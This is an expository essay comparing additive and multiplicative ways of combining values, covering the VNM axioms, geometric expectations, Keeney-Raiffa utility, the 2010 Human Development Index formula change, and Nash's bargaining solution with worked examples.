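# Multiplying values instead of adding them: Nash products and geometric expectations as alternatives to additive utility

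## Sums, products and the axioms of expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. The agent may be a person, a firm, a couple or a computer program. Almost any agent wants several things, and its options rarely serve them all equally well. For example, the job with the higher salary may have longer hours. To choose, the agent needs a rule that combines several values into one ranking of its options.

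The usual rule is to score each option on each value, multiply each score by a weight for how much that value matters, and add the results. The alternative is to multiply the scores. The mathematician John Nash used a product in 1950 to identify the deal that two bargainers should reach. The Kelly criterion, which gamblers and investors use to decide how much of their money to stake, also relies on multiplication. More recently, Scott Garrabrant has argued in a series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality that averages built on multiplication deserve a larger place in the theory of rational choice.

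A common objection to multiplying values is that rational agents maximize expected utility, and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what they proved and on which product an agent uses, since at least three different calculations are called products.

### Lotteries and expected utility

A component utility measures how well an outcome serves one of the agent's values or, if the agent is a group, one of its members. On a scale from 0 to 1, a flat might score 0.9 for price and 0.1 for location.

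Most choices do not lead to one outcome for certain. Decision theorists use the word lottery for any set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, whether or not anyone is gambling. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, with the probabilities as weights:

EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ)

Here o₁ to oₖ are the possible outcomes, p₁ to pₖ their probabilities, and u the function that gives each outcome its utility.

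The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities can be derived from preferences, using a traveller who ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1. Bangkok's utility is then found from the probability at which the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket that gives Cardiff with that probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If the probability is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

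The end points were arbitrary. If Amsterdam had been set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and the numbers would describe the same preferences. These utilities therefore have no natural zero or unit, and two people's utilities share no common scale. Two travellers may give identical answers about every ticket even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Combining utilities across people, whether by adding or multiplying, requires something more than their choices between lotteries.

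### The four axioms

So far we have assumed that the traveller values a ticket by its average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this rule from four conditions on preferences, now called the VNM axioms.

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A traveller who has no preference between Bangkok and Amsterdam, but isn't indifferent between them either, violates completeness. The condition is easier to accept when the options are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a set of investment portfolios, which an investor can plausibly rank, with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

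Transitivity rules out circular preferences. A traveller who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, must like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

The construction of Bangkok's utility relies on continuity, the condition that whenever one option ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle. This excludes outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. Many people say they would accept no risk of death for ten dollars, but the encyclopedia's entry observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

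Most of the argument over products concerns the remaining axiom, independence. It requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which of the two the agent prefers. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and is offered a choice of two raffle tickets. Both give a 60 percent chance of Cardiff. One gives a 40 percent chance of Bangkok, and the other a 40 percent chance of Amsterdam. Under independence, the traveller must prefer the ticket with Bangkok, because the chance of Cardiff is the same on both and should not affect the comparison.

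The Stanford entry states the axiom in one direction, from the plain comparison to the mixed one, but the theorem also requires the converse. Without it, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam could still value even the smallest chance of Cardiff as much as Cardiff for certain, and no average of utilities can represent those preferences.

People often violate independence, even though it seems harmless in the abstract. The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one option pays $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400. When tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble on $2,500, presumably because the first option no longer guarantees a payment. An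 agent that satisfies independence could not switch, because the change is the same in both options. Decision theorists still disagree about whether people should revise such choices or the axiom should be abandoned.

### What the theorem proves and what it leaves open

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

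This sketch of the proof assumes a finite set of outcomes. By continuity, every outcome is exactly as good as some ticket between the best outcome and the worst. By independence, the agent can swap each prize in a lottery for its equivalent ticket without liking the lottery any more or less. After all the swaps, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the lottery with the greater total chance of the best outcome is better. A lottery's total chance of the best outcome is its expected utility. For the traveller, a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a 37.5 percent chance of Cardiff, so it ranks below a ticket with a 40 percent chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise.

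*On The Independence Axiom*, an essay that argues for dropping the axiom, emphasizes that independence makes preferences linear in probabilities. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff matters exactly as much when Cardiff's chance starts at 0 percent as when it starts at 50 percent.

The axioms concern how an agent treats probabilities and do not constrain how the utility u of a single outcome depends on the agent's several values. The function could be a weighted sum of component utilities, their product, or the smallest of them. The theorem therefore does not imply that rational agents add up their values, although people often infer this from the claim that rational agents maximize expected utility.

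The word "utility" invites confusion because it names two different functions, which *On The Independence Axiom* separates. One represents only how an agent ranks outcomes it can have for certain, so any numbers in the right order will do. The other is the VNM function, in which the spacing between numbers reflects the gambles the agent would accept. Averaging makes sense only when the spacing is meaningful. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes labelled 2 and 4, and another to outcomes labelled 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the label 5 to 10 preserves the ranking of outcomes but raises the second toss's average to 5, above the first's.

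### The weighted sum and the weighted product

Take an outcome with component utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ and give each value a positive weight w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The additive rule scores the outcome by the weighted sum

S = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

and the multiplicative rule by the weighted product

P = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × … × uₙ^wₙ

The weights in the product are exponents, because multiplying a component by a weight would scale every option's product by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. When all the weights equal 1, P is the plain product.

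A product of positive numbers can always be turned into a sum by taking logarithms:

ln P = w₁ ln u₁ + w₂ ln u₂ + … + wₙ ln uₙ

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the option with the largest P also has the largest ln P. Maximizing the product is therefore the same policy as maximizing the weighted sum of the logarithms. An option that scores (0.5, 0.5) has a product of 0.25, and one that scores (0.9, 0.1) has a product of 0.09. The sums of their logarithms are about −1.39 and −2.41, so both methods rank the first option higher. If the original scores are added with equal weights, the two options tie.

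The equivalence holds only for positive numbers. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the product is no longer a sensible measure of value when scores are negative, because an option that scores −3 and −2 would get 6. An agent that multiplies must therefore decide where zero lies on each of its scales, which an agent using a weighted sum never has to do.

### Three kinds of product

When the outcome is certain, an agent that multiplies its values only has to compute one product. With a lottery it also has to take averages, and the result can depend on whether it averages before or after multiplying. For example, an agent with two values might face a fair coin flip in which heads leads to an outcome that scores (0.9, 0.1) on those values and tails leads to one that scores (0.1, 0.9).

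| Kind of product | Numbers to multiply | Calculation for the coin flip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of outcome scores | The two values' scores within each outcome, before averaging | ½ × (0.9 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.9) | 0.09 |
| Product of expected utilities | The two values' averages over the whole lottery | (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9) | 0.25 |
| Geometric expectation | A single utility's levels in the different outcomes | 0.9^½ × 0.1^½ | 0.3 |

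The product of outcome scores is low because one value does badly whichever way the coin lands. The product of expected utilities is higher because each value has an even chance of doing well and averages 0.5.

An agent using a weighted sum gets the same result whether it adds or averages first, because the average of sums equals the sum of averages. With weights of ½, the coin flip scores 0.5 either way. The two products, however, can lead to different choices. Suppose the alternative to the coin flip is a certain outcome scoring (0.4, 0.4), with a product of 0.16. An agent that maximizes the product of outcome scores takes the certain outcome, because the coin flip gives only 0.09. An agent that maximizes the product of expected utilities flips the coin, which gives 0.25.

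Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error towards several goals at once, have faced the same choice of whether to average or multiply first. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example that multiplies two objectives. One policy has expected returns 50% higher than another's on both objectives, so it scores higher if the averaging comes first. But its product is zero in every run, so the other policy scores higher if the multiplying comes first.

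The right order depends on what the agent cares about. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, suggest averaging first for a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and is affected only by the long-run averages of speed and power use. A patient who will go through a treatment only once should instead combine the good and bad effects within each possible result before averaging. The choice is less clear for a person deciding where to live, who decides once but may still think it fair that each value had a chance of being satisfied.

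The results 0.25 and 0.09 differ because the two scores are negatively correlated. The expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations plus the covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high at the same time. In the coin flip, one score is 0.4 above its average whenever the other is 0.4 below, so the covariance is −0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If separate coins determined the two scores, the covariance would be zero and both calculations would give 0.25. Igarashi and Oh (2026), in *Fair Division of Lotteries*, use this fact to study how to divide items of uncertain worth. They assume that each person's utility for each item varies independently of all the others, so an allocation that maximizes the product of expected utilities also maximizes the expected product. Within one agent, that assumption will often fail, because the same event tends to help one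 value at the expense of another.

The label "Nash product", or "Nash social welfare" when the components belong to different people, also leaves open whether expectations are taken before or after multiplying. Igarashi and Oh evaluate it both before and after the uncertainty resolves. In *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026), it is a product of expected utilities, with the utility each person could expect from a random assignment subtracted first.

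The geometric expectation is a different sort of object. It can involve just one utility, and it multiplies that utility's levels across possible outcomes, each raised to the power of its probability:

G[V] = V₁^p₁ × V₂^p₂ × … × Vₖ^pₖ

In the coin flip, the agent's first value scores 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails. Its arithmetic mean is 0.5 and its geometric expectation is 0.3, so the bad outcome lowers the geometric figure much more. The link with logarithms also holds here. As Garrabrant explains in *The Geometric Expectation*, G[V] is the exponential of the expected logarithm of V, so maximizing G[V] is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm.

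Garrabrant also describes Nash bargaining as a geometric expectation, taken over uncertainty about which of the bargainers one is. This rule first takes the ordinary average over outcomes for each person, then the geometric average of those results across people. With equal weights, the coin flip scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the square root of the 0.25 in the table. Taking a square root does not change any ranking, so the rule ranks options the same way as the product of expected utilities. It is easy to mistake for the geometric expectation of a single utility.

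A commenter on *should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility* questioned whether the geometric expectation of a utility means anything, since utility is by definition the function whose ordinary expectation an agent's behaviour maximizes. That is correct if utilities merely describe preferences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also allows for an agent that starts with utilities and needs a norm for what to prefer. Such an agent has a real choice about which average to maximize. For positive numbers, the two views translate into each other. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) shows that an agent maximizing the geometric expectation of V has the logarithm of V as its VNM utility.

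The product of expected utilities cannot be translated in this way. An agent maximizing it values the coin flip at 0.25 but each outcome, if certain, at only 0.09, so it prefers flipping the coin to getting either outcome for certain. Whether an agent that multiplies its values satisfies the VNM axioms therefore depends on which product it maximizes.

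## How a product forces balance among values

Suppose an agent has 10 free hours to divide between two values, and nothing is uncertain. Each hour spent on a value raises its component utility by 1, so spending x hours on the first value and 10 − x on the second gives component utilities of (x, 10 − x).

### Dividing a budget of ten

An agent using a weighted sum maximizes

S = w₁x + w₂(10 − x) = 10w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)x

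S rises steadily with x if w₁ is the larger weight and falls steadily if w₂ is. The best choice is therefore to give all ten hours to the value with the higher weight. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent gives the second value no time, and swapping the weights moves all ten hours to it. If the weights are equal, every split gives the same S.

An agent that multiplies maximizes

P = x(10 − x) = 25 − (x − 5)²

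The squared term is never negative, so P reaches its peak of 25 at x = 5. A split of 9 and 1 gives a product of 9, and a split of 10 and 0 gives 0.

When the two values have exponents a and b, it is easier to work with the logarithm, ln P = a ln x + b ln(10 − x). Moving a little more time to the first value changes ln P at the rate a/x − b/(10 − x). This rate falls as x grows, so the best split is where it reaches zero:

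a/x = b/(10 − x), which gives x = 10 × a/(a + b)

With exponents a and b, the first value gets the share a/(a + b) of the budget and the second gets b/(a + b). Exponents of 3 and 2 give 6 hours and 4 hours, while exponents of 0.51 and 0.49 give 5.1 and 4.9. A small change in the weights now causes only a small change in the allocation.

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and they often use it because the spending shares do not depend on prices. The same holds when the budget is time. If each point of the second value takes two hours instead of one, an agent with equal exponents still puts 5 hours into each value and gets (5, 2.5). The change halves the product for every possible split, so their ranking does not change. Under the linear sum, the same change can move the entire budget from one value to the other.

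### Percentage changes and the approach to zero

Scores trade off by percentage change in a product and by absolute change in a sum. With equal exponents, a 10% gain in one score offsets a loss of about 9.1% in the other, since 1.1 × 0.909 ≈ 1. With unequal exponents, each percentage change counts in proportion to the exponent on that score.

At (5, 5), one unit is the same percentage of both scores, so the agent trades them one for one. At (9, 1), the agent would give up nine times as much of the first score for a small gain in the second. At (9.9, 0.1), the rate is 99 to 1. In general, a small gain in the second score is worth (b/a) × (u₁/u₂) times as much of the first, which grows without limit as u₂ approaches zero. When u₂ is zero, no amount of the first value can make up for the lack of the second.

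How strongly a rule penalizes imbalance is a matter of degree. The product belongs to a family of averages known as power means. For two equally weighted scores, the power mean raises each score to a power r, averages the results and undoes the power:

M = ((u₁^r + u₂^r)/2)^(1/r)

With r = 1, this is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way as an equally weighted sum. As r approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean √(u₁u₂), which ranks them the same way as the plain product. As r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smaller of the two scores. All these averages give (5, 5) a value of 5, but they score lopsided outcomes very differently.

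| r | Average | Value of (9, 1) | Trade-off rate at (9, 1) | Trade-off rate at (9.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | Between sum and product | 4 | 3 | About 10 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 3 | 9 | 99 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 81 | 9,801 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | No limit | No limit |

The trade-off rate is the number of units of the first score that are worth one unit of the second, for small changes. As r decreases, the geometric mean (r = 0) is the first of these averages to give every outcome with a zero score a value of zero. An outcome of (10, 0) has a value of 2.5 when r = ½, but zero when r is 0 or below.

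### Sums can balance too

The weighted sum favored an extreme split because every hour was worth as much as the one before. Most things people value have diminishing returns, which gives an additive agent a reason to spread its time too. Suppose each component utility is the square root of the hours spent. Five hours on each of two values gives √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, while ten hours on one gives √10 ≈ 3.16. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the best split is about 6.9 hours and 3.1. If the component utilities are logarithms of the hours, the additive agent divides its time exactly as the multiplying agent did above.

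Multiplication does not guarantee balance either. Suppose an agent divides 10 hours between two values, and each score grows exponentially with the hours spent on it. The product is then e^x × e^(10 − x) = e^10 for every split, so the agent has no reason to prefer an even one. Balance depends on both the combining rule and how each score grows with time. We therefore cannot tell whether an agent adds or multiplies its values just because it divides its time evenly. Decision analysts distinguish the two by asking about gambles.

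### Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility

The standard treatment is the 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) had circulated the manuscript as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. They call the dimensions on which outcomes differ attributes, such as the performance of a machine part or its lifetime. They ask which conditions on an agent's preferences allow the agent to score the attributes separately and then combine the scores.

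The main condition is utility independence. Panchal's lecture slides for engineers, *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, illustrate it with a gamble. For a fixed lifetime, a person names the guaranteed level of performance that would be exactly as good as an even chance of the best or worst performance. If changing the lifetime never changes the answer for this or any other such gamble, performance is utility independent of lifetime. A person who would gamble with their income when healthy but not when ill violates the condition.

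Because a VNM utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit, changing the lifetime can then only shift and stretch the utility of performance. When the condition holds in both directions, the overall utility must take the form

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂

Here u₁, u₂ and u all run from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best. The constant k₁ is the utility of an outcome that is best on the first attribute and worst on the second, k₂ is the utility of the opposite outcome, and k₁₂ = 1 − k₁ − k₂. If k₁₂ is zero, the utility is a weighted sum. Otherwise, writing K for k₁₂/(k₁k₂), we can rearrange the formula into a product:

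1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂)

This form is multiplicative in a looser sense than the plain product, because each factor has a constant added to it. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, an outcome with the best performance and the worst lifetime has a utility of 0.3, where the plain product would give zero. An outcome scoring (0.5, 0.5) has a utility of 0.4, so the balanced outcome beats the lopsided one. The form does not always favour balance, though. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.7, the balanced outcome has a utility of 0.6 and loses to the lopsided outcome, which has a utility of 0.7.

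An agent's preference between two coin flips shows which case applies. In the first flip, both attributes turn out well or both turn out badly. In the second, exactly one turns out well. Each attribute has the same chances in both flips, so an additive agent is indifferent between them. An agent that prefers the first flip treats the attributes as complements, and K is positive. An agent that prefers the second treats them as substitutes, and K is negative.

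The coin flip between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) has an expected product of outcome scores of 0.09. A flip between (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1) has an expected product of 0.41, so an agent that multiplies within outcomes strongly prefers its values to rise and fall together. An agent that maximizes the product of expected utilities rates both flips at 0.25 and is indifferent between them. It therefore passes the test for additive utility even though it has no additive utility function, because the test is valid only for preferences that satisfy the VNM axioms, and this agent's preferences violate them.

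With three or more attributes, the analyst also needs preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) gives a theorem that the utility must be additive or multiplicative if one attribute is utility independent of all the rest and each pair containing that attribute is preferentially independent of the remaining ones. The utility is additive if the constants kᵢ sum to 1. Otherwise it is multiplicative, with K positive if the sum is less than 1 and negative if it is more than 1.

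Keeney (1974) points out in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* that decision makers can reasonably judge whether these conditions hold, because the conditions involve only trade-offs between two attributes or gambles over one. For his doctoral dissertation, Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had to balance the share of requested blood that the hospital could not supply against the share of its stock that went unused past the legal limit of 21 days. Keeney checked that utility independence held for both and derived a function that he thought represented her preferences reasonably well.

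### When the utility is a pure product

For a pure product, with no added constants, *Multi-Attribute Decision-Making in Individual and Social Choice* (Bossert and Peters, 1998) uses a weaker form of utility independence and a condition on worst levels. With two attributes, the worst level of the first must make the whole outcome as bad as possible, whatever the level of the second. This holds for the lifespan of a machine part, since a part that fails immediately is worthless however well it would have performed, but not for the location of a flat, since a flat in a terrible location still provides shelter.

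Their proof is short in this case. Utility independence gives

u(y, z) = f(z) + g(z) × u(y, z\*)

where y and z are the levels of the two attributes and (y\*, z\*) is a reference outcome better than the worst. Set the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the reference outcome's to 1. When y is at its worst level, the utility is 0 whatever z is, so f(z) must be 0 throughout. Setting y to y\* then shows that g(z) equals u(y\*, z). The utility of any outcome is therefore u(y, z\*) × u(y\*, z), a product with one factor for each attribute.

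Because this product is a VNM utility function, an agent that maximizes its expectation satisfies all four axioms, just as an additive agent does.

As with any VNM utility function, the spacing of the numbers matters when outcomes are uncertain. Compare a certain (0.5, 0.5) with an even chance of (0.8, 0.8) or (0.1, 0.1). The certain outcome has a product of 0.25 and the gamble has an expected product of 0.325, which favors the gamble. Taking the square root of each product before averaging gives 0.5 for the certain outcome and 0.45 for the gamble, which favors the certain outcome.

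A multiplicative utility also needs a limit on how good or bad things can get. Fishburn and Keeney (1975) show in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* that a utility with no bound in either direction must be additive, unless the agent's preferences over some attribute reverse. In a plain product of two factors, for example, preferences reverse when one factor becomes negative, because raising the other then makes the outcome worse.

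### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ranks countries by life expectancy, education and income in its Human Development Index (HDI). It converts each into an index that is 0 at a fixed minimum and 1 at a fixed maximum, using the logarithm of income. In 2010 UNDP switched from the arithmetic mean of the three indices, which adds them, to the geometric mean, which multiplies them. A country with indices of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an arithmetic mean of 0.70 and a geometric mean of about 0.62.

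Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who both worked for UNDP's Human Development Report Office, explain the reasons for the change in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Under the old formula, a high score on one dimension could make up for a low score on another at a constant rate, however low the second one fell. They consider this implausible, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They see the geometric mean as a compromise between that formula and an index equal to the lowest of the three scores, which would allow no compensation at all. They also prefer it because rescaling a component leaves its rankings unchanged, whereas rescaling can change the arithmetic mean's rankings. The drawback is that a country at the minimum on one dimension scores zero overall, so they recommend treating the minimums as subsistence levels.

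Martin Ravallion objected to the resulting trade-offs in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011). He calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, it was $0.51 a year, less than 0.3% of average income. In the richest countries, it was about $9,000. The index would therefore have counted a policy as progress if it raised average income in Zimbabwe by $0.52 a year but shortened life expectancy by a year.

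These figures follow from the percentage rule. The 2010 bounds were 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy, and $163 and $108,211 for income. With those bounds, an arithmetic mean would have valued a year of life at roughly 10% of average income in every country. The geometric mean multiplies that figure by the ratio of the country's income index to its health index. Zimbabwe's income was barely above the minimum, so its income index was less than 3% of its health index, and the value of a year of life fell by the same factor. The arithmetic mean would have made the richest country's valuation 460 times the poorest country's, matching the ratio of their incomes, but the geometric mean made it more than 17,000 times as large.

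The same rule explains why, by Ravallion's count, the switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. It raised the value only where the income index was higher than the health index. The product gave most weight to whichever dimension was closest to zero, as its supporters wanted. In the poorest countries that was income, even though people there also died young.

Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's report office, replied on its behalf in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead different kinds of life, and is neither a utility function nor a measure of social welfare. On this view, the 17,000-to-1 ratio reflects how little extra income adds to capabilities in a rich country, not the worth of a year of life. He also defended the change on the principle that a country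 should care more about improving health after a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, than it did before, which the old formula ruled out. He answered critics who said the new formula made Africa look worse by pointing out that the region's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average, compared with 64.1% under the old one.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this defence inconsistent. How far one dimension can substitute for another is itself a matter of trade-offs, so UNDP could not change the formula because of concerns about substitution and then dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant. He seems right about this, whatever the index is supposed to measure.

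Ravallion also denied that imperfect substitution requires a geometric mean. He proposed instead the economist Satya Chakravarty's index, which raises each component to a power between 0 and 1 before averaging. This is a sum with diminishing returns, and it ranks countries the same way as a power mean between the arithmetic and geometric means. Rodríguez objected that Ravallion's version dropped the logarithm of income without justifying the change.

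*The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a later article in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, concludes that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. It traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to construct an index without either fault.

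## Nash bargaining and the case for a product

One reason Klugman and Kovacevic gave for using a geometric mean in the HDI was that rescaling a component leaves the index's rankings unchanged. The same property is central to the best-known argument for multiplying utilities, in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who can both gain by cooperating but have to agree on how.

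### The bargaining problem

Nash gave the example of Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money. Each man's utility for a collection of goods is the sum of his utilities for the goods in it.

| Good | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
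| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Many trades would benefit both men. If Bill swaps his book for Jack's pen, for instance, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. Nash wanted a rule that would pick one of the available agreements.

Nash described the situation by the set of utility pairs that the two people can reach by agreement and a disagreement point, the pair they get if they do not cooperate. Without a deal, Bill and Jack each keep their own goods. Nash set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, so every utility is a gain or loss compared with no deal.

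The two can also leave the outcome to chance. If the pairs (12, 5) and (6, 7) are both attainable, a coin toss between them gives expected utilities of (9, 6). By varying the probabilities, Bill and Jack can reach every point on the straight line between any two attainable pairs. Mathematicians call a set with this property convex.

Nash showed that, under four conditions, the two bargainers should choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. Each gain is a difference in expected utility, so the rule multiplies expected utilities and can rank a coin toss above both of its outcomes. For example, if two people want a prize that they cannot share, under Nash's rule they should toss a coin for it.

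### Nash's four axioms

Pareto efficiency rules out any agreement when another would make both people better off. Symmetry applies when swapping the two people's utilities in every attainable pair leaves the set of pairs unchanged. It requires both people to gain the same amount, which Nash took to express equal bargaining skill.

Invariance to rescaling means that multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change which agreement the rule selects. Nash did not list this as a separate assumption. He used VNM utilities, which have no natural unit, so an agreement that depended on the unit would depend on an arbitrary choice.

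The most disputed axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some options are removed but the agreement the rule selected is still available, the rule must select it again. Nash argued that two people who would accept an agreement as fair should be willing to rule out, in advance, options they would not have chosen. This axiom is different from the VNM independence axiom, despite the similar name.

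Each axiom excludes rules that the other three allow. Without Pareto efficiency, the rule could be that the two people never make a deal. Without symmetry, it could be a weighted product that favors one of them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which examines how agents with different values might cooperate without communicating, also covers this weighted version. Without invariance to rescaling, the rule could be to maximize the sum of the gains, with ties going to the more equal split. Without independence of irrelevant alternatives, it could depend on the best outcome each person could have hoped for.

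### Why only the product satisfies them

The largest product of Bill's and Jack's gains is 60. Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. No other pair of gains has the same product, because a coin toss between two different pairs with equal products would give expected gains with a higher product.

Nash's proof begins with a change of units. Dividing Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5 moves the agreement to (1, 1), where the product is 1. Because the rule is invariant to rescaling, this does not change which agreement it selects.

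In the new units, no attainable pair of gains can add up to more than 2. Suppose (2.5, 0) were attainable. A lottery with a 10 percent chance of that pair and a 90 percent chance of (1, 1) would give (1.15, 0.9), which has a product of 1.035. That is impossible, because the highest attainable product is 1. The same reasoning applies to any pair (1 + a, 1 + b) where a + b is positive. A lottery with a small probability t of reaching it has the product

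(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab

When t is small enough, the last term is too small to matter and the product exceeds 1.

All attainable pairs therefore lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Nash encloses them in a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on this line. If every pair in the square were attainable, symmetry would require equal gains, and Pareto efficiency would select (1, 1), the best pair with equal gains. The actual attainable set lies within the square and contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to select (1, 1) from it too. This is (12, 5) in the original units.

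The proof also connects Nash's rule to adding. In the adjusted units, Nash's agreement equalizes the gains and maximizes their sum. In the original units, it maximizes a weighted sum, with weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack. These weights depend on the gains in the agreement itself, so they usually change with the set of options, unlike the fixed weights in Harsanyi's theorem, a well-known argument for additive rules.

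### Multiplying one person's utility by 100

Now suppose we multiply all of Jack's utilities by 100.

| Agreement | Bill's gain | Jack's gain | Sum | Product | Sum with Jack × 100 | Product with Jack × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill gives the book, whip and bat for the pen, toy and knife | 14 | 4 | 18 | 56 | 414 | 5,600 |
| Bill also gives the ball | 12 | 5 | 17 | 60 | 512 | 6,000 |
| Bill gives everything and gets nothing | −12 | 10 | −2 | None, as Bill loses | 988 | None, as Bill loses |

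Several agreements reach the highest possible sum in the original units, which is 18. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so the sum falls if Bill gives it to Jack. The product rises, however, because Bill's gain falls by a seventh while Jack's rises by a quarter.

After the change, Jack's number for every good is higher than Bill's, so the sum is highest when Bill gives everything away. Even if we exclude agreements in which someone loses, maximizing the sum leaves Bill with no gain. Every product is 100 times as large as before, so Nash's agreement still has the highest product.

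Choosing by the sum requires knowing how a unit of Bill's utility compares with a unit of Jack's, which their VNM utilities do not determine. The product requires only a zero point for each person, although the result can depend heavily on where that point lies. The product therefore appeals to people, including Garrabrant, who doubt that utilities can be compared across persons. The same doubt can arise within one person. A composer may know which risks she would take with her music and which with her family life, yet have no common unit for the two.

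Another response is to put the utilities on a common scale and then add them. Treutlein objects that this can leave someone worse off than with no deal. In one example, two players' utilities have the same variance, so scaling by variance scales both by the same factor. Adding them then favors an outcome in which the first player loses 1 and the second gains 3. Nash's rule would leave both players where they were, because no available outcome benefits the first.

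Because Nash's agreement doesn't depend on the units of each person's utility, it also doesn't depend on how much is at stake for each person. If Jack really did care about the goods a hundred times as much, the agreement would be the same. The product doesn't favor people in need either. When two people divide $100 and utility is proportional to money for both, each gets $50. But if one person's utility is the square root of the money, perhaps because that person is poor and the first dollars matter most, that person gets only about $33.

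### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Suppose utility is again proportional to money for both people, but the second can legally receive at most $50 of the $100. Nash's rule still gives each of them $50, because this limit removes only options that the rule did not select. Critics of the axiom think the limit should matter, since the first person can still hope for the full $100 and the second for only half of it.

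Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution. Their rule gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain. With the limit in place, the largest possible gains are $100 and $50, and each person gets two-thirds of their own, or about $67 and $33.

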